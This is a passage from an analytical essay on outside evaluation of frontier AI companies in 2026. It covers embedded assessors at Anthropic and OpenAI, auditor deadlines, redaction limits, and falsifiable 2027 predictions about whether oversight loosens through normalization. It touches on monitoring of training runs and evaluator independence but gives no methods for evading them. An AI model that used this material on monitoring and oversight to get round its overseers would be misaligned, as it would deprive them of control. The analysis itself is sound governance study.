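Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of independent oversight "perhaps the most advanced" of the four mechanisms in AI. Soon after their article appeared, several companies gave outsiders more access.

| Date | Arrangement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
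| November 2026 | OpenAI names four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI agrees the scope, can redact confidential information and can request delays |
| December 31, 2026 | Deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors | The companies choose to take part and do the hiring |
| January 31, 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards for internal controls | The commitments are voluntary |

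Anthropic described the first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI the second in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Reuters reported the two deadlines in December 2026 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six companies include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

"Erosion", taken literally, describes these changes poorly. As recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) before publication. The November terms, as written, give the company less control.

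Barkett and colleagues could answer that they define erosion as a relationship becoming more collaborative and less adversarial. An evaluator who works inside a company might come to see things as its staff do, much as the FAA came to trust Boeing. The danger is real, but if shutting evaluators out and letting them in both count as erosion, no arrangement could be evidence against the theory.

They recommend a better standard, in which evaluators have access that does not depend on the developer's cooperation, get their funding elsewhere, and are free to publish. The new arrangements fail the first requirement because they are voluntary. An auditor that a company hires and pays also fails the second. The early evidence on the third is mixed. In November, METR criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which suggests some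 independence. But METR's own assessment of that speed-up appeared without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it.

The timing only partly supports the idea that companies were learning from an accident, because the July attack may have sped up the move toward outside review but can't have started it. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR published a review of one of those reports.

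Government pressure and imitation are also plausible causes. The companies signed the White House commitments on September 29, before either embedding announcement, and OpenAI made its announcement about a month after Anthropic. Meeting the government's deadlines would show that companies can comply with an agreement, but it would show very little about what they learned.

### Predictions for 2027

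The simplest forecast for most individual rules is that they won't change, so a prediction is useful only if it specifies a change. If a rule stays the same, that should not count as evidence for either theory.

| What to check by December 31, 2027 | Expected from normalization | Expected from learning |
|---|---|---|
| First five usable policy revisions | At least four are looser | At most one is looser |
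| Stated reasons for looser rules | A good record so far | New tests or findings about the specific risk |
| OpenAI's monitoring of training runs | Covers fewer kinds of runs | Covers more kinds, or less capable models |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Shrinks after a critical report | Grows after a critical report |
| Outside auditors | Need company approval to publish | Gain the right to publish without it |

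The monitoring prediction is the easiest to score. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI will have a reason to cut it if a year passes without another incident. Researchers should look only at which runs the company has to monitor. A drop in the computing power used wouldn't be evidence of normalization, since better software could monitor the same runs with less.

Researchers should record the auditing terms that each company agrees to by December 31, 2026, and compare them with the terms a year later. The January standards may lead several companies to tighten their policies at about the same time. Researchers would count those revisions as one, and only rules that go beyond the standards would suggest that a company had learned something for itself.

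In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI that automates AI research, so that AI tools would not trigger it merely by keeping progress from slowing. In November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected, so the change had not kept it below the threshold. If Anthropic narrows the definition again in 2027 and then says that its models no longer qualify, that would be better evidence for normalization than the July change was.

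Another serious accident early in the year would make the test less informative, because both theories predict that companies will tighten their rules after a disaster. A year without a serious accident would distinguish the theories better, because only normalization predicts that companies will loosen their rules simply because nothing has gone wrong.
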